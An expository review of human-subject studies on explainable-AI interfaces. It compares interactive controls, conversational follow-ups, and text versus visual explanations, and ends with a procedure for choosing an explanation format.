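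Changing internal features also lets users test the explanation, as Birardi and Paulo did when they swapped one state's features for another's. Designers who offer this control need to limit how far users can strengthen a feature, because a model may behave strangely at levels of activity that never occur in normal use.

In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz reviewed 91 publications that they found in December 2020 and distinguished interfaces for inspecting a model from interfaces for adjusting it. A user might inspect a model by changing an applicant's details to see how the prediction responds, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Adjusting a model might involve moving the threshold in a criminal-justice model until its decisions match the user's idea of fairness. The user could do this by trial and error without understanding much about the model, so success at adjusting it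 is weak evidence that an explanation worked.

### Checking solutions as text, code or a graph

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (October 2025), Zhou and colleagues compared plain reasoning text with three interactive versions. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates at two US universities, after excluding four who worked unusually quickly or slowly. The students checked solutions that the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for school-level word problems. Most solutions contained a planted error of one of nine kinds, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or an invented fact.

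Each student saw ten solutions in a single format. The plain version gave the problem, the written steps and the final answer. The interactive text split the steps into blocks, with buttons to move forwards and back. The code version had one line of pseudo-code per step, beside a panel that tracked the value of each variable. The graph showed quantities as nodes and operations as arrows between them. Students marked each solution correct or incorrect and named the faulty step in any they thought was incorrect.

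| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The three did not differ significantly in how accurately students judged the solutions, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

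The scores for judging solutions are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who marked everything incorrect would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. A student who catches seven of the nine wrong solutions and accepts the correct one scores 80%. If a new format makes her suspicious enough to reject all ten, her score rises to 90%, although she no longer distinguishes good solutions from bad ones. The study was also too small to measure how often each format led students to reject correct solutions, since it had about 31 students per format and each saw only one correct solution.

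Suspicion can't easily explain the results for locating errors. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who picked a step at random would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. The 19-point gap between plain text and the graph therefore suggests that students actually found more of the planted errors.

It is less clear what helped them. All the interactive versions also placed the problem beside the solution, listed the key quantities in a summary, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. A student who sees "apples: 12" in the summary can notice a step that uses 21 without pressing any buttons. No group saw these aids, or a graph, on a static page. The interactive graph and the interactive text both had the aids, and students using the graph did 5 points better at judging solutions, a difference that was not significant. The code version did not reveal its steps one at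 a time, yet students did about as well with it as with the interactive text. So the study gives little reason to credit either the graph or the step-by-step display in particular.

Zhou and colleagues also appear to have made a mistake in their published statistics. They report the same overall result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, for locating errors and for time. Different measurements would almost never give identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The result for time is especially doubtful, because times varied by about 40 seconds within each group while the formats' averages differed by less than seven seconds. The comparisons between pairs of formats have separate statistics and may be sound.

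Even if all its figures are right, the study measured how well people catch planted errors, not how well they can predict a model's behaviour. These interactive formats look promising for people who have to verify solutions, provided the formats also help when most solutions are right.

### Changing the input and watching the output

Editing an input is a more direct way to learn what a model does. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach with 199 online workers and a model that sorted applicants to graduate school into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The model gave fixed weights to fifteen attributes, such as test scores and grades. Some workers could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision update, while others could only scroll through fixed profiles. Half of each group also saw a bar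 chart of how the attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then took a twelve-question quiz about the model. One question was whether an applicant would gain more from raising her verbal or her quantitative test score by 15 points. Three questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden so that people could not answer from common sense. The averages below add each group's published difference to the control group's result.

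| What people saw | Questions right, out of 12 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 minutes |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 minutes |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 minutes |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 minutes |
| Adjustable profiles and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 minutes |

Cheng and colleagues report that people with interactive explanations gave about two more correct answers and took 4.75 minutes longer than people with static ones. Those figures appear to count the control group among the people with static explanations. Among only the four groups that had explanations, interactivity added 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers and a little over four minutes. That gain is still substantial, and larger than the gain from adding the chart. Trust in the model did not differ between groups, so better understanding did not increase trust.

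The extra time may be part of how the controls helped, because people who experiment get more practice. The groups with fixed profiles could have studied them for longer but chose not to. Another possible explanation is that people still had the tool open during the quiz, in which case those with adjustable profiles could have entered the applicant described in a question and read off the answer.

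The model was also unusually easy to learn by experiment. Its weights were fixed, so raising a test score by 15 points added the same amount to every applicant's total. A worker who tried this on one applicant learned something about all of them. In most neural networks, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people many more chances to experiment but got much less encouraging results. Their 173 online workers first guessed whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in its label. The label and confidence updated as they worked. They could not change the experience that the review described, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent rude staff. Each worker did this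 for 20 practice reviews and ten test reviews, making an average of 7.5 edits to each, so a typical worker saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

Some groups also saw explanations during practice, mostly highlighted words. None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. Workers correctly guessed 57.1% of BERT's labels without explanations, 56.4% with LIME's highlighting and 60.5% with the most successful type of explanation. For the simpler model, which just adds up weights for individual words, they guessed 53.1% correctly without explanations and 54.5% with the weights highlighted.

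Every group could edit the reviews, with or without explanations, so the study can't show whether editing helped. The accuracy figures also include guesses workers made before they had edited much. But if free access to a model were enough to make its behaviour predictable, people who had tried a couple of hundred inputs should have guessed correctly more than 53% to 61% of the time.

Some explanations helped workers lower BERT's confidence, even in the test reviews, where the explanations were no longer shown. The most useful aid was a list of 40 words, the 20 most closely associated with each label, together with highlighting. Both the list and the highlighting came from a simple model trained to imitate BERT.

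| Explanation of BERT during practice | Average fall in confidence on test reviews | Test reviews with label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME highlighting | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated-gradients highlighting | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Highlighting from the simple model | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same, with the list of 40 words | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

Only the last row is clearly better than no explanation, so adding a static list of words helped people more than highlighting that updated with every edit. The difference is probably due to content rather than format, because the list covered the model's general tendencies, whereas LIME and integrated gradients explained one review at a time.

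Workers could lower the model's confidence without being able to predict its labels because the two tasks require different knowledge. A worker can push BERT away from "fake" by deleting a single word they know counts towards it, but predicting the label requires weighing that word against everything else in the review. This may also be why people learned more from Cheng and colleagues' admissions tool, which had only fifteen attributes to weigh.

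*Interactivity x Explainability* looks more closely at how people use editing controls. Its 24 participants could change six features of a bird, such as its wing colour. Each feature had two options, giving 64 possible images. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one feature at a time and usually restored it before trying another. Twelve participants found the controls overwhelming, and 11 could not separate the effects of different edits. Yet 20 thought editing helped them understand the model's general reasoning. Six used it to correct their reading of a static chart that had confused them, for instance by changing a feature's colour and watching which bar moved.

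The study's evidence is mainly ratings and comments, and people's ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions. The explanations were also mock-ups, so the researchers decided how each would respond to an edit. The results are therefore better evidence of how people use such controls than of what they would learn about a real model.

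### Finding cases worth a closer look

Participants in the same study found filters and labels easier to use than edits. They could drag a slider to hide the less important parts of an explanation, and 12 of the 24 said this made the explanation less overwhelming. Another version named a part of the bird when the user pointed at it. People preferred these labels to both the static display and the editable images. One participant said the labels contained more information but were easier to take in, because each appeared only when she wanted it.

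Filters should matter more in a large collection, where nobody can read everything. *ExCritique* (November 2026) tested this with 16 people who develop or evaluate AI models. They reviewed explanations that a model had written for its answers to questions about images. Software had already given each explanation separate scores for how much of it the image supports, how well it distinguishes the model's answer from the alternatives, and how many of the relevant objects it mentions. Participants had ten minutes with each interface to find faulty explanations or questionable scores.

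In the interactive version, participants could select a range on each score's chart and see only the explanations that fell within all three ranges, while the spreadsheet let them sort by only one score at a time. One participant wanted cases that scored high on distinguishing the answer but low on mentioning relevant objects. He found them in two clicks with the filters, whereas the spreadsheet required tedious scrolling.

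| Average per person in ten minutes | Interactive version | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations examined | 6.25 | 5.56 |
| Possible problems flagged | 2.44 | 1.69 |

The difference in problems flagged was 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.47. The difference in explanations examined was not significant, so the filters seem to have led people to more suspicious cases without making them work much faster. Nobody checked independently whether the problems were real, and participants may also have flagged more cases because the filters made it easy to select ones whose scores disagreed. Participants rated the spreadsheet slightly higher for usability, at 72.5 out of 100 compared with 69.7 for the interactive version, and some found the interactive version's map cluttered.

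Several participants used the details behind a score to question it. In one example from the paper, the model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, when the right answer was that they compete. Its explanation received a perfect score for mentioning relevant objects because it mentioned both animals. A reviewer who saw only the score would have had no reason to doubt it. Both interfaces contained these details, so the example supports giving people access to the evidence behind a score, whether or not the display has filters.

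### Asking follow-up questions

The controls described so far require users to know what they are looking at, but in a conversation they can ask what a heatmap is. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested whether such conversations help people choose between image classifiers. In each of five questions, their 120 participants saw heatmaps from three classifiers that had given the same label to a photograph. Using only the heatmaps, they chose the classifier they expected to be most accurate on new photographs. In one question, the best classifier's heatmap covered a cat's head and body, while another's included the background.

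Half of the participants then spent about 15 minutes discussing a different heatmap with what they believed was an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half reread the written material for 15 minutes. Everyone then answered the same five questions again. Guessing would score 33%.

| Type of heatmap | What people did between tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Had a conversation | 38% | 53% |
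| LIME | Reread the material | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Had a conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reread the material | 81% | 79% |

Conversation raised scores by 10 to 15 points, or about half to three-quarters of a question. The type of heatmap made a much bigger difference. Before any conversation, people with Grad-CAM scored more than 40 points higher than people with LIME, at least on these photographs.

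The people who talked to the expert also received more information than the people who reread the page. An expert who explains that a good classifier should ignore the background has nearly told the participant how to answer the test. A written page of common questions and answers might have worked as well. Researchers could test this by giving a third group the transcript of someone else's conversation. If that group improved just as much, the benefit would come from the answers rather than from being able to ask questions.

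Even the experts found many of the questions hard to anticipate, which supports the case for conversation. Several participants thought that a heatmap showed physical heat, and one asked how the system could measure it when an animal in a picture "isn't generating heat". Others confused the method that drew the heatmap with the model that classified the photograph. Testing only whether people can find the red area would miss both misunderstandings.

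Zhang and colleagues sorted 397 questions by topic. The largest groups concerned the basics of explanation methods (95), how those methods work (91) and the basics of machine learning (85). Only 16 were about reading the diagram, which they take as a sign that the heatmaps were easy to understand. That conclusion doesn't follow from the low count, because people who misread the colours without realising it would not ask about them.

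Another 42 questions were requests for other explanations or comparisons, such as how the model would classify a photograph containing both fish and people. To answer that question properly, a system has to run the model on such a photograph. A language model that only reads the existing explanation can only make a plausible guess, which the user may mistake for a test result. A designer can connect the language model to the model being explained and label each answer as a test result or general background.

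People who had conversations also trusted the heatmaps more, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale, while rereading had little effect on trust. The researchers had chosen photographs for which the better classifier had the more sensible heatmap, so greater trust was reasonable here. The study does not show whether such conversations would help people reject a misleading heatmap or make them more likely to accept it.

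### Choosing a default view

Many users will look only at what is on the screen when the explanation opens. *Interactivity x Explainability* recommends a static default view with enough information for a first interpretation, so people can choose whether to use the controls. Chromik and Butz describe a similar approach called progressive disclosure, in which users get a summary first and can ask for more detail. In one of their examples, a recommendation has a "Why?" button that opens a simple bar chart, and another button opens a more detailed chart that compares several recommendations.

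Progressive disclosure reduces clutter, but users can miss whatever is behind a button. Players in the game study with text and audio explanations overlooked text that was already on screen, so designers shouldn't assume that users will find a hidden panel. Anything that could change the user's decision belongs in the default view, but the definition of a chart's axis can stay hidden until someone asks for it.

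A designer can record which controls people use, but use alone does not show that a control helped. Zhou and colleagues logged every click on their playback buttons but did not report whether students who clicked more found more errors. Even if those students did find more errors, they might have been more careful to begin with. A better test is to remove one control for a random half of users and compare their accuracy with that of the rest.

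### Limiting the controls without hiding combinations

Because participants struggled to separate the effects of several edits, *Interactivity x Explainability* suggests limiting users to one edit at a time and a small range of options. This makes cause and effect easier to see but can hide how the model works. If an image has six parts with two options each, single edits produce only six of the 63 alternatives to the original.

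Suppose a model labels a bird a falcon only if its wings are narrow and its tail is long. A user starts with a broad-winged, short-tailed hawk. Narrowing the wings or lengthening the tail alone barely changes the model's score for falcon, so she concludes that neither feature matters. She would discover her mistake only by changing both together.

Software can look for such combinations on the user's behalf. For two edits $a$ and $b$, it can calculate

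$$I_{ab}=f(a,b)-f(a)-f(b)+f(0)$$

where $f(0)$ is the model's score for the original image, $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are its scores after each edit alone, and $f(a,b)$ is its score after both. If the effects simply add up, $I_{ab}$ is zero. If the falcon score is 0.1 for the original, 0.2 after either edit and 0.9 after both, $I_{ab}$ is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. The interface can start with single edits, then suggest the pair of edits with the largest value. With 64 images, a computer can check every pair before the user begins.

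### Guiding exploration

Bove (2023) lists unguided exploration among the problems that can make explanations less useful. A small study by Chromik, *Making SHAP Rap* (2021), illustrates the difficulty. Sixteen people explored an interface for a model that estimated the risk that a borrower would miss a loan repayment. The interface showed how each fact about a borrower raised or lowered the estimate, both in single cases and across all cases, and explained the charts in words when users pointed at them. After exploring freely for 10 to 15 minutes, the participants predicted the model's estimates for six loan requests, with the overall view still available.

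Six of the 16 participants did worse than random guessing. Eleven had said they understood at least which facts mattered most, but only six of those 11 beat random guessing. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether exploring the explanation helped or confused people. It does show that people can explore an explanation for a quarter of an hour, feel that they understand it and still be unable to use it. Several participants valued the written explanations, and one also asked for a summary of each loan request.

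A tool can guide users by giving them a starting point. *ExCritique* has five preset filters, including one for explanations that the image supports but that don't clearly favour the model's answer. A tool for editing inputs could offer a short series of experiments, such as changing the wing, then the background, then both. Users could explore freely once they had seen what a useful experiment looks like.

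### When users test only what they already believe

*Interactivity x Explainability* warns that people might keep editing an image until the explanation matches what they already thought. Static displays carry a similar risk, but users who have run their own experiments may be harder to persuade that they are wrong.

Suppose she believes that a model recognises hawks by their broad wings, when it actually looks for open sky. She tries five photographs of broad-winged birds in flight, and the model labels all five "hawk". Both explanations predicted that result, so she has learned nothing about which is right. In terms of probability,

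$$\frac{P(\text{wings}\mid r)}{P(\text{sky}\mid r)}=\frac{P(\text{wings})}{P(\text{sky})}\times\frac{P(r\mid \text{wings})}{P(r\mid \text{sky})}$$

where $r$ is the result of an experiment. If both explanations make "hawk" equally likely, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were, however many such photographs she tries. A broad-winged bird on a branch is a much better test. If the wing explanation gives a 90% chance of "hawk" and the sky explanation gives 10%, then a result of "hawk" multiplies the odds in favour of wings by nine, and any other label divides them by nine.

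An interface can encourage a user to test her explanation of the model by asking what she thinks the model relies on, then suggesting an input for which her explanation and a rival one predict different outputs. It can also ask her to predict each result before revealing it, as Arora and colleagues did before each round of editing. Committing to a prediction first makes a mistake harder to overlook. Her predictions also let the designer track simulatability. If her accuracy isn't rising after 20 or 30 experiments, the designer has good reason to replace free exploration with a stated rule, a set of contrasting cases or a simpler model.

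## Choosing between words, pictures and both

A designer who doesn't let users explore freely usually has to choose between a few sentences and a picture. In several experiments that compared the two directly, text often helped people more when they had to say how a system worked. But doctors who had to catch an AI model's mistakes did worse with text alone than with heatmaps.

### Doctors checking an AI model's advice

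In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students, seeking people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers selected cases so that the model was right 70% of the time.

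Each participant saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different model, so that their opinion of one would not affect their opinion of the next. In fact, the same classifier made every suggestion. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. A language component trained on hospital radiology reports generated the written explanations, which could cover a finding's location, size, severity and certainty, as well as other possible diagnoses.

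Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct, and the analysis split the explanations into a better and a worse half. These ratings did not measure faithfulness.

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when the researchers took account of whether the suggestion was right and how good the explanation was:

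| Situation | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wrong | Text against both | −7.3 points |
| Suggestion wrong | Text against heatmap | −6.2 points |
| Suggestion right, explanation poor | Text against both | +5.7 points |
| Suggestion right, explanation poor | Text against heatmap | +6.6 points |
| Explanation as good or bad as the suggestion | Both against no explanation | +6.3 points |
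| Explanation as good or bad as the suggestion | Both against text | +7.1 points |
| Explanation as good or bad as the suggestion | Both against heatmap | +4.5 points |

Text explanations made people more likely to agree with the model, which helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. The most dangerous combination was a wrong suggestion with a fairly accurate text explanation, where people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than those who saw no explanation.

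The overall average hides this because the gains and losses offset each other. With 30% of suggestions wrong, a loss of 7.3 points on those cases lowers overall accuracy by 2.2 points, and a gain of about 3 points on the other 70% makes up for it. If both effects stayed the same for a model that was right 95% of the time, people with text would be about 2.6 points more accurate overall, but would still accept more of the wrong suggestions. A hospital would have to weigh that gain against the harm that a wrong diagnosis can do.

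### Why text hid errors and heatmaps exposed them

Part of the reason is probably that the language component received the model's suggestion before it wrote anything, so it could produce a plausible description of pneumonia for a patient who didn't have it. Kayser and colleagues also suggest that people trusted the text because it sounded assertive or human, but they did not vary its tone, so the study can't separate the effect of tone from that of content. The text also contained details that a heatmap can't show, so the two conditions did not carry the same information.

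Fluent wording can cover up a mistake in a written explanation, but not in a heatmap. If the model suggests pneumonia and the heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can see that something is wrong. In one of the study's examples, the model wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the error.

Explanations of wrong suggestions usually contained much less correct information than explanations of right ones, so an incoherent heatmap was a useful warning here that the suggestion was wrong, though it could also be a false alarm. Accuracy with heatmaps fell by 4.9 points when a poor map accompanied a right suggestion or a good map accompanied a wrong one.

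Combining text and heatmaps helped most when good explanations accompanied correct suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. In those cases, accuracy estimated from the researchers' statistical model was about 84% with both formats, 79% with heatmaps alone, and 77% with text alone or no explanation. People who saw both could check whether the text described the area highlighted on the heatmap. But users don't know in advance which cases these are, and in the remaining cases accuracy with both formats fell by 3.9 points (p = 0.06).

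Participants liked text best and heatmaps least, ranking heatmaps slightly below no explanation. They also judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors might well have picked text alone, even though doctors accepted the most errors with that format.

### When text improved understanding

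In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) compared text and graphics in a study of 293 people, most of them students. Participants imagined using a weather app to decide whether to leave a delicate tree outside overnight, and a sleep app that recommended getting up earlier. One group saw no explanation of how the apps worked, another saw two sentences, and a third saw line graphs. For the weather app, the text gave the number of degrees by which the temperature might differ from the forecast, and the graph showed the same range as a band around the predicted line.

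People who read the text picked the correct description of how the app worked more often than people who saw the graphics, and felt they understood it better. Hein and colleagues had expected people to find the graphics more satisfying, but they found the text more satisfying. The researchers designed the two versions to contain the same information, so this is some of the best evidence that format itself matters. However, there was only one comprehension question per app, and participants answered it by choosing among four written descriptions, which may have been easier for people who had just read a written explanation.

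A 2025 experiment with 280 online workers tested importance scores, rules and counterfactuals, each presented as either a bar chart or a bulleted list of much the same facts. They explained models that predicted a person's risk of obesity or of reoffending. Participants had to pick out the facts that the model had used.

The type of explanation affected people's choices more than the format did. In the obesity task, people found more of the relevant facts with text when the explanation was a rule or a set of scores, and with a chart when it was a counterfactual. The reoffending task showed no clear pattern. Charts made people more confident in their predictions in the obesity task, but not in the reoffending task. Only 20 people per task saw each combination of explanation type and format, so the result for counterfactuals may be due to chance. Picking out facts that an explanation mentions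 is easier than predicting what the model will do next.

### When people preferred pictures

Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, asked 66 people to judge three explanations of a book recommendation: a sentence naming similar books the person had read, a graph of the person's books with lines between those that had readers in common, and a SHAP chart. The graph was the most popular; 29 people ranked it first and only 13 ranked it last. But people scored higher on "objective understanding" with the sentence than with the graph (p = 0.046).

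That score is weak evidence in favour of text. To measure understanding, Delarue and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements about the recommendation. One was that the system had recommended the book because it resembled their earlier choices, which was exactly the reason given in the sentence. Another was that preferences shared with other readers had counted only a little. The lines in the graph represented shared readers, so someone who read it correctly had good reason to disagree. The formats carried different information, and people scored higher if they repeated the information in the text.

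Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) matched the content of their visual and text explanations more carefully in *Visual or Textual*. Their system recommends videos and articles to students based on concepts the students have marked as unclear. The visual version used coloured bands, bar charts and a word cloud to show how closely an item matched those concepts, and the text version gave the same similarity scores in sentences. All 54 participants tried both. They rated the visual version higher for trust (5.64 against 5.28 out of 7) and satisfaction (4.21 against 4.01 out of 5), and 46 of them preferred it. Ratings for transparency and control did not differ significantly.

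Some of this preference may come from convenience. The text version hid its main scores behind a button, while the visual version displayed them, and several participants mentioned not having to click. Ain and colleagues also conclude that visuals led to more "appropriate trust", meaning that people relied on the system when it was right and not when it was wrong. But the study didn't test whether participants rejected bad recommendations, so visuals may have made participants trust every recommendation more.

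Lay users in a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues preferred visual explanations but performed better with text, according to summaries by Ain and colleagues and by Delarue and colleagues. Neither summary mentions whether the two versions contained the same information.

In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) asked 160 online workers to rate answers from a search assistant. The assistant presented its confidence and the answer's limitations either in words or visually, with similar content in both formats. They found no significant advantage for either format, but with ten conditions and about 16 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

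### Why the results disagree

| Study | Same information? | Understanding or accuracy | Preference or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | No | Text worse when advice was wrong | Text preferred |
| Hein and colleagues | Yes, by design | Text better | Text more satisfying |
| 280-person experiment (2025) | Nearly | Mixed | Charts raised confidence in one task |
| Delarue and colleagues | No | Text better than graph, on a test that favoured it | Graph preferred |
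| Ain and colleagues | Yes, but text took more clicks | No test | Visuals preferred and trusted more |
| Łajewska and colleagues | Roughly | No test | No clear difference |

Differences in expertise don't explain this pattern well. Szymanski and colleagues found that lay users did better with text. In Delarue and colleagues' study, people who knew a lot about AI scored higher with text than with the graph, while people who knew little showed no significant difference. But only 11 people were in the low-knowledge group, too few to show that the two groups differed. Ain and colleagues found no sign that technical expertise or familiarity with charts changed people's ratings of the two formats.

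These studies also measured different kinds of expertise, and a doctor who knows a great deal about lungs may know very little about heatmaps. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants relied too much on text despite their medical training, though specialist radiologists might have done so less.

The difference in tasks better explains the difference in results. Hein and colleagues asked people how a system worked, which they could answer by taking in the explanation and remembering it. Kayser and colleagues asked people whether a particular suggestion was right, which required them to doubt the explanation. Text that is easy to absorb and believe should help with the first task and may hurt with the second.

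The two studies also differed in the quality of their explanations. Hein and colleagues gave people only correct information about the apps, so nobody could lose points by believing it. In the X-ray study, both the suggestions and the explanations could be wrong. Because the studies differed in both task and explanation quality, only an experiment that varied the two separately could show which matters more.

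*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) varied the quality of explanations. In the study, 136 people with different levels of birdwatching experience identified species, first alone and then with an AI model's advice. One group received explanations in sentences and the other received example photographs. Some explanations were wrong even though the advice was right. Both the correctness of the explanations and people's expertise affected how they relied on the model and how well they did with it.

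The two groups in that study had different information, because a sentence describes a bird's features while an example photograph shows another bird for comparison. People may also like bird pictures for what they show. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), participants tended to prefer image prototypes to a list of bird parts, partly because the prototypes marked where each part was in their own photograph. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues later reported in *Imperfections of XAI* that a person's cognitive style, or usual way of processing information, also affects decisions with different formats. Studies may therefore disagree partly because their participants differed.

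Preferences also differed between the studies. Doctors preferred text to heatmaps, while students preferred coloured charts to text. These results are compatible because a blurry heatmap and a tidy bar chart are both visual but otherwise have little in common.

### Making two formats work together

Showing two formats together may not help. In Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment, a composite of four explanations did not clearly help people predict a model's output. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing a second explanation that corrects a likely misreading of the first without repeating it. For example, a heatmap might lead a doctor to think every coloured area counts in favour of pneumonia. A useful caption would tell her that one of them counted against it.

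The second explanation must also be produced independently of the first if people are to use it as a check. If a language model writes a caption based on a heatmap, the caption will usually agree with the map, so a doctor who compares them learns little about whether the suggestion is right. In the X-ray study, the software produced the text and the map by different methods, so they could disagree.

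The order of picture and text may matter too. *Multimodal Data Comprehension* (2026) describes eight people who thought aloud while reading ordinary data charts. They noticed a sudden drop, wondered about it, and then read that the rules had changed that year. All eight had a moment of recognition at some point when text followed a chart. Showing the picture first gives people a chance to form their own idea. But a false explanation could be just as satisfying, so these moments are not evidence that the order helps people catch errors.

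Putting short labels on a picture is a simpler way to combine words and pictures. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on charts with text, describes experiments in which useful annotations improved people's understanding of data. Participants in those experiments did not have to judge an AI model, but with a labelled chart, users at least don't have to guess what a coloured band means.

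### A procedure for choosing a format

1. Write down what the user has to do and what happens if she believes a wrong explanation. If she has to catch the model's errors, don't give her text alone unless a test has shown that it is safe. The evidence for this rule comes mainly from one study of X-rays, so it is thinner for other kinds of work.

2. List the information she needs, and check whether a sentence or two can hold all of it. If so, start with text, which also needs the least training to read. If the information is a fine visual detail or a comparison of many numbers, start with a picture and label it in words.

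3. Find the closest case in the table below and use its format as a first version.

4. Add a second format only if it corrects a likely misreading or lets the user check the first. Kayser and colleagues' participants took about 7 seconds longer per X-ray with both formats than with no explanation, so the addition should earn its time.

| User and task | First version to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
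| A newcomer who needs to know how a system works or how far to trust its figures | One or two plain sentences | Fair: Hein and colleagues matched the content, but used a written test |
| A doctor who checks advice against an image | Heatmap and text together | Fair for chest X-rays, thin elsewhere: Kayser and colleagues |
| An auditor who suspects that an image model relies on the background | Heatmaps on several examples | Good when location is the whole answer: Colin and colleagues |
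| A researcher who needs to recognise what activates an image feature | Top and bottom examples with a short caption | Thin: people did well with photographs, but only an AI judge has compared them with sentences |
| A student or programmer who checks a model's reasoning | Separate steps beside the problem, with key quantities in view | Fair for finding planted errors, thin on whether a graph beats text: Zhou and colleagues |
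| An applicant who wants a different decision | A written list of the main factors, with more than one route to success | Fair for the content, thin for the format: Upadhyay and colleagues |
| A student who is choosing a video to watch | A simple coloured chart, with text on request | Thin: Ain and colleagues measured only opinions |

5. Test the first version against the most plausible alternative. Include cases where the advice is right but the explanation is poor, and cases where the advice is wrong but the explanation is convincing. Report each kind of case separately, as Kayser and colleagues did.

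6. Assign formats at random in that test, then let a new group choose between them. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) follows this plan. Its first study gave each person one fixed format, and its second gave 24 other people a graph, direct text and a story together. If people do best with one format but keep choosing another, the designer can make the better one the default and leave the other a click away.
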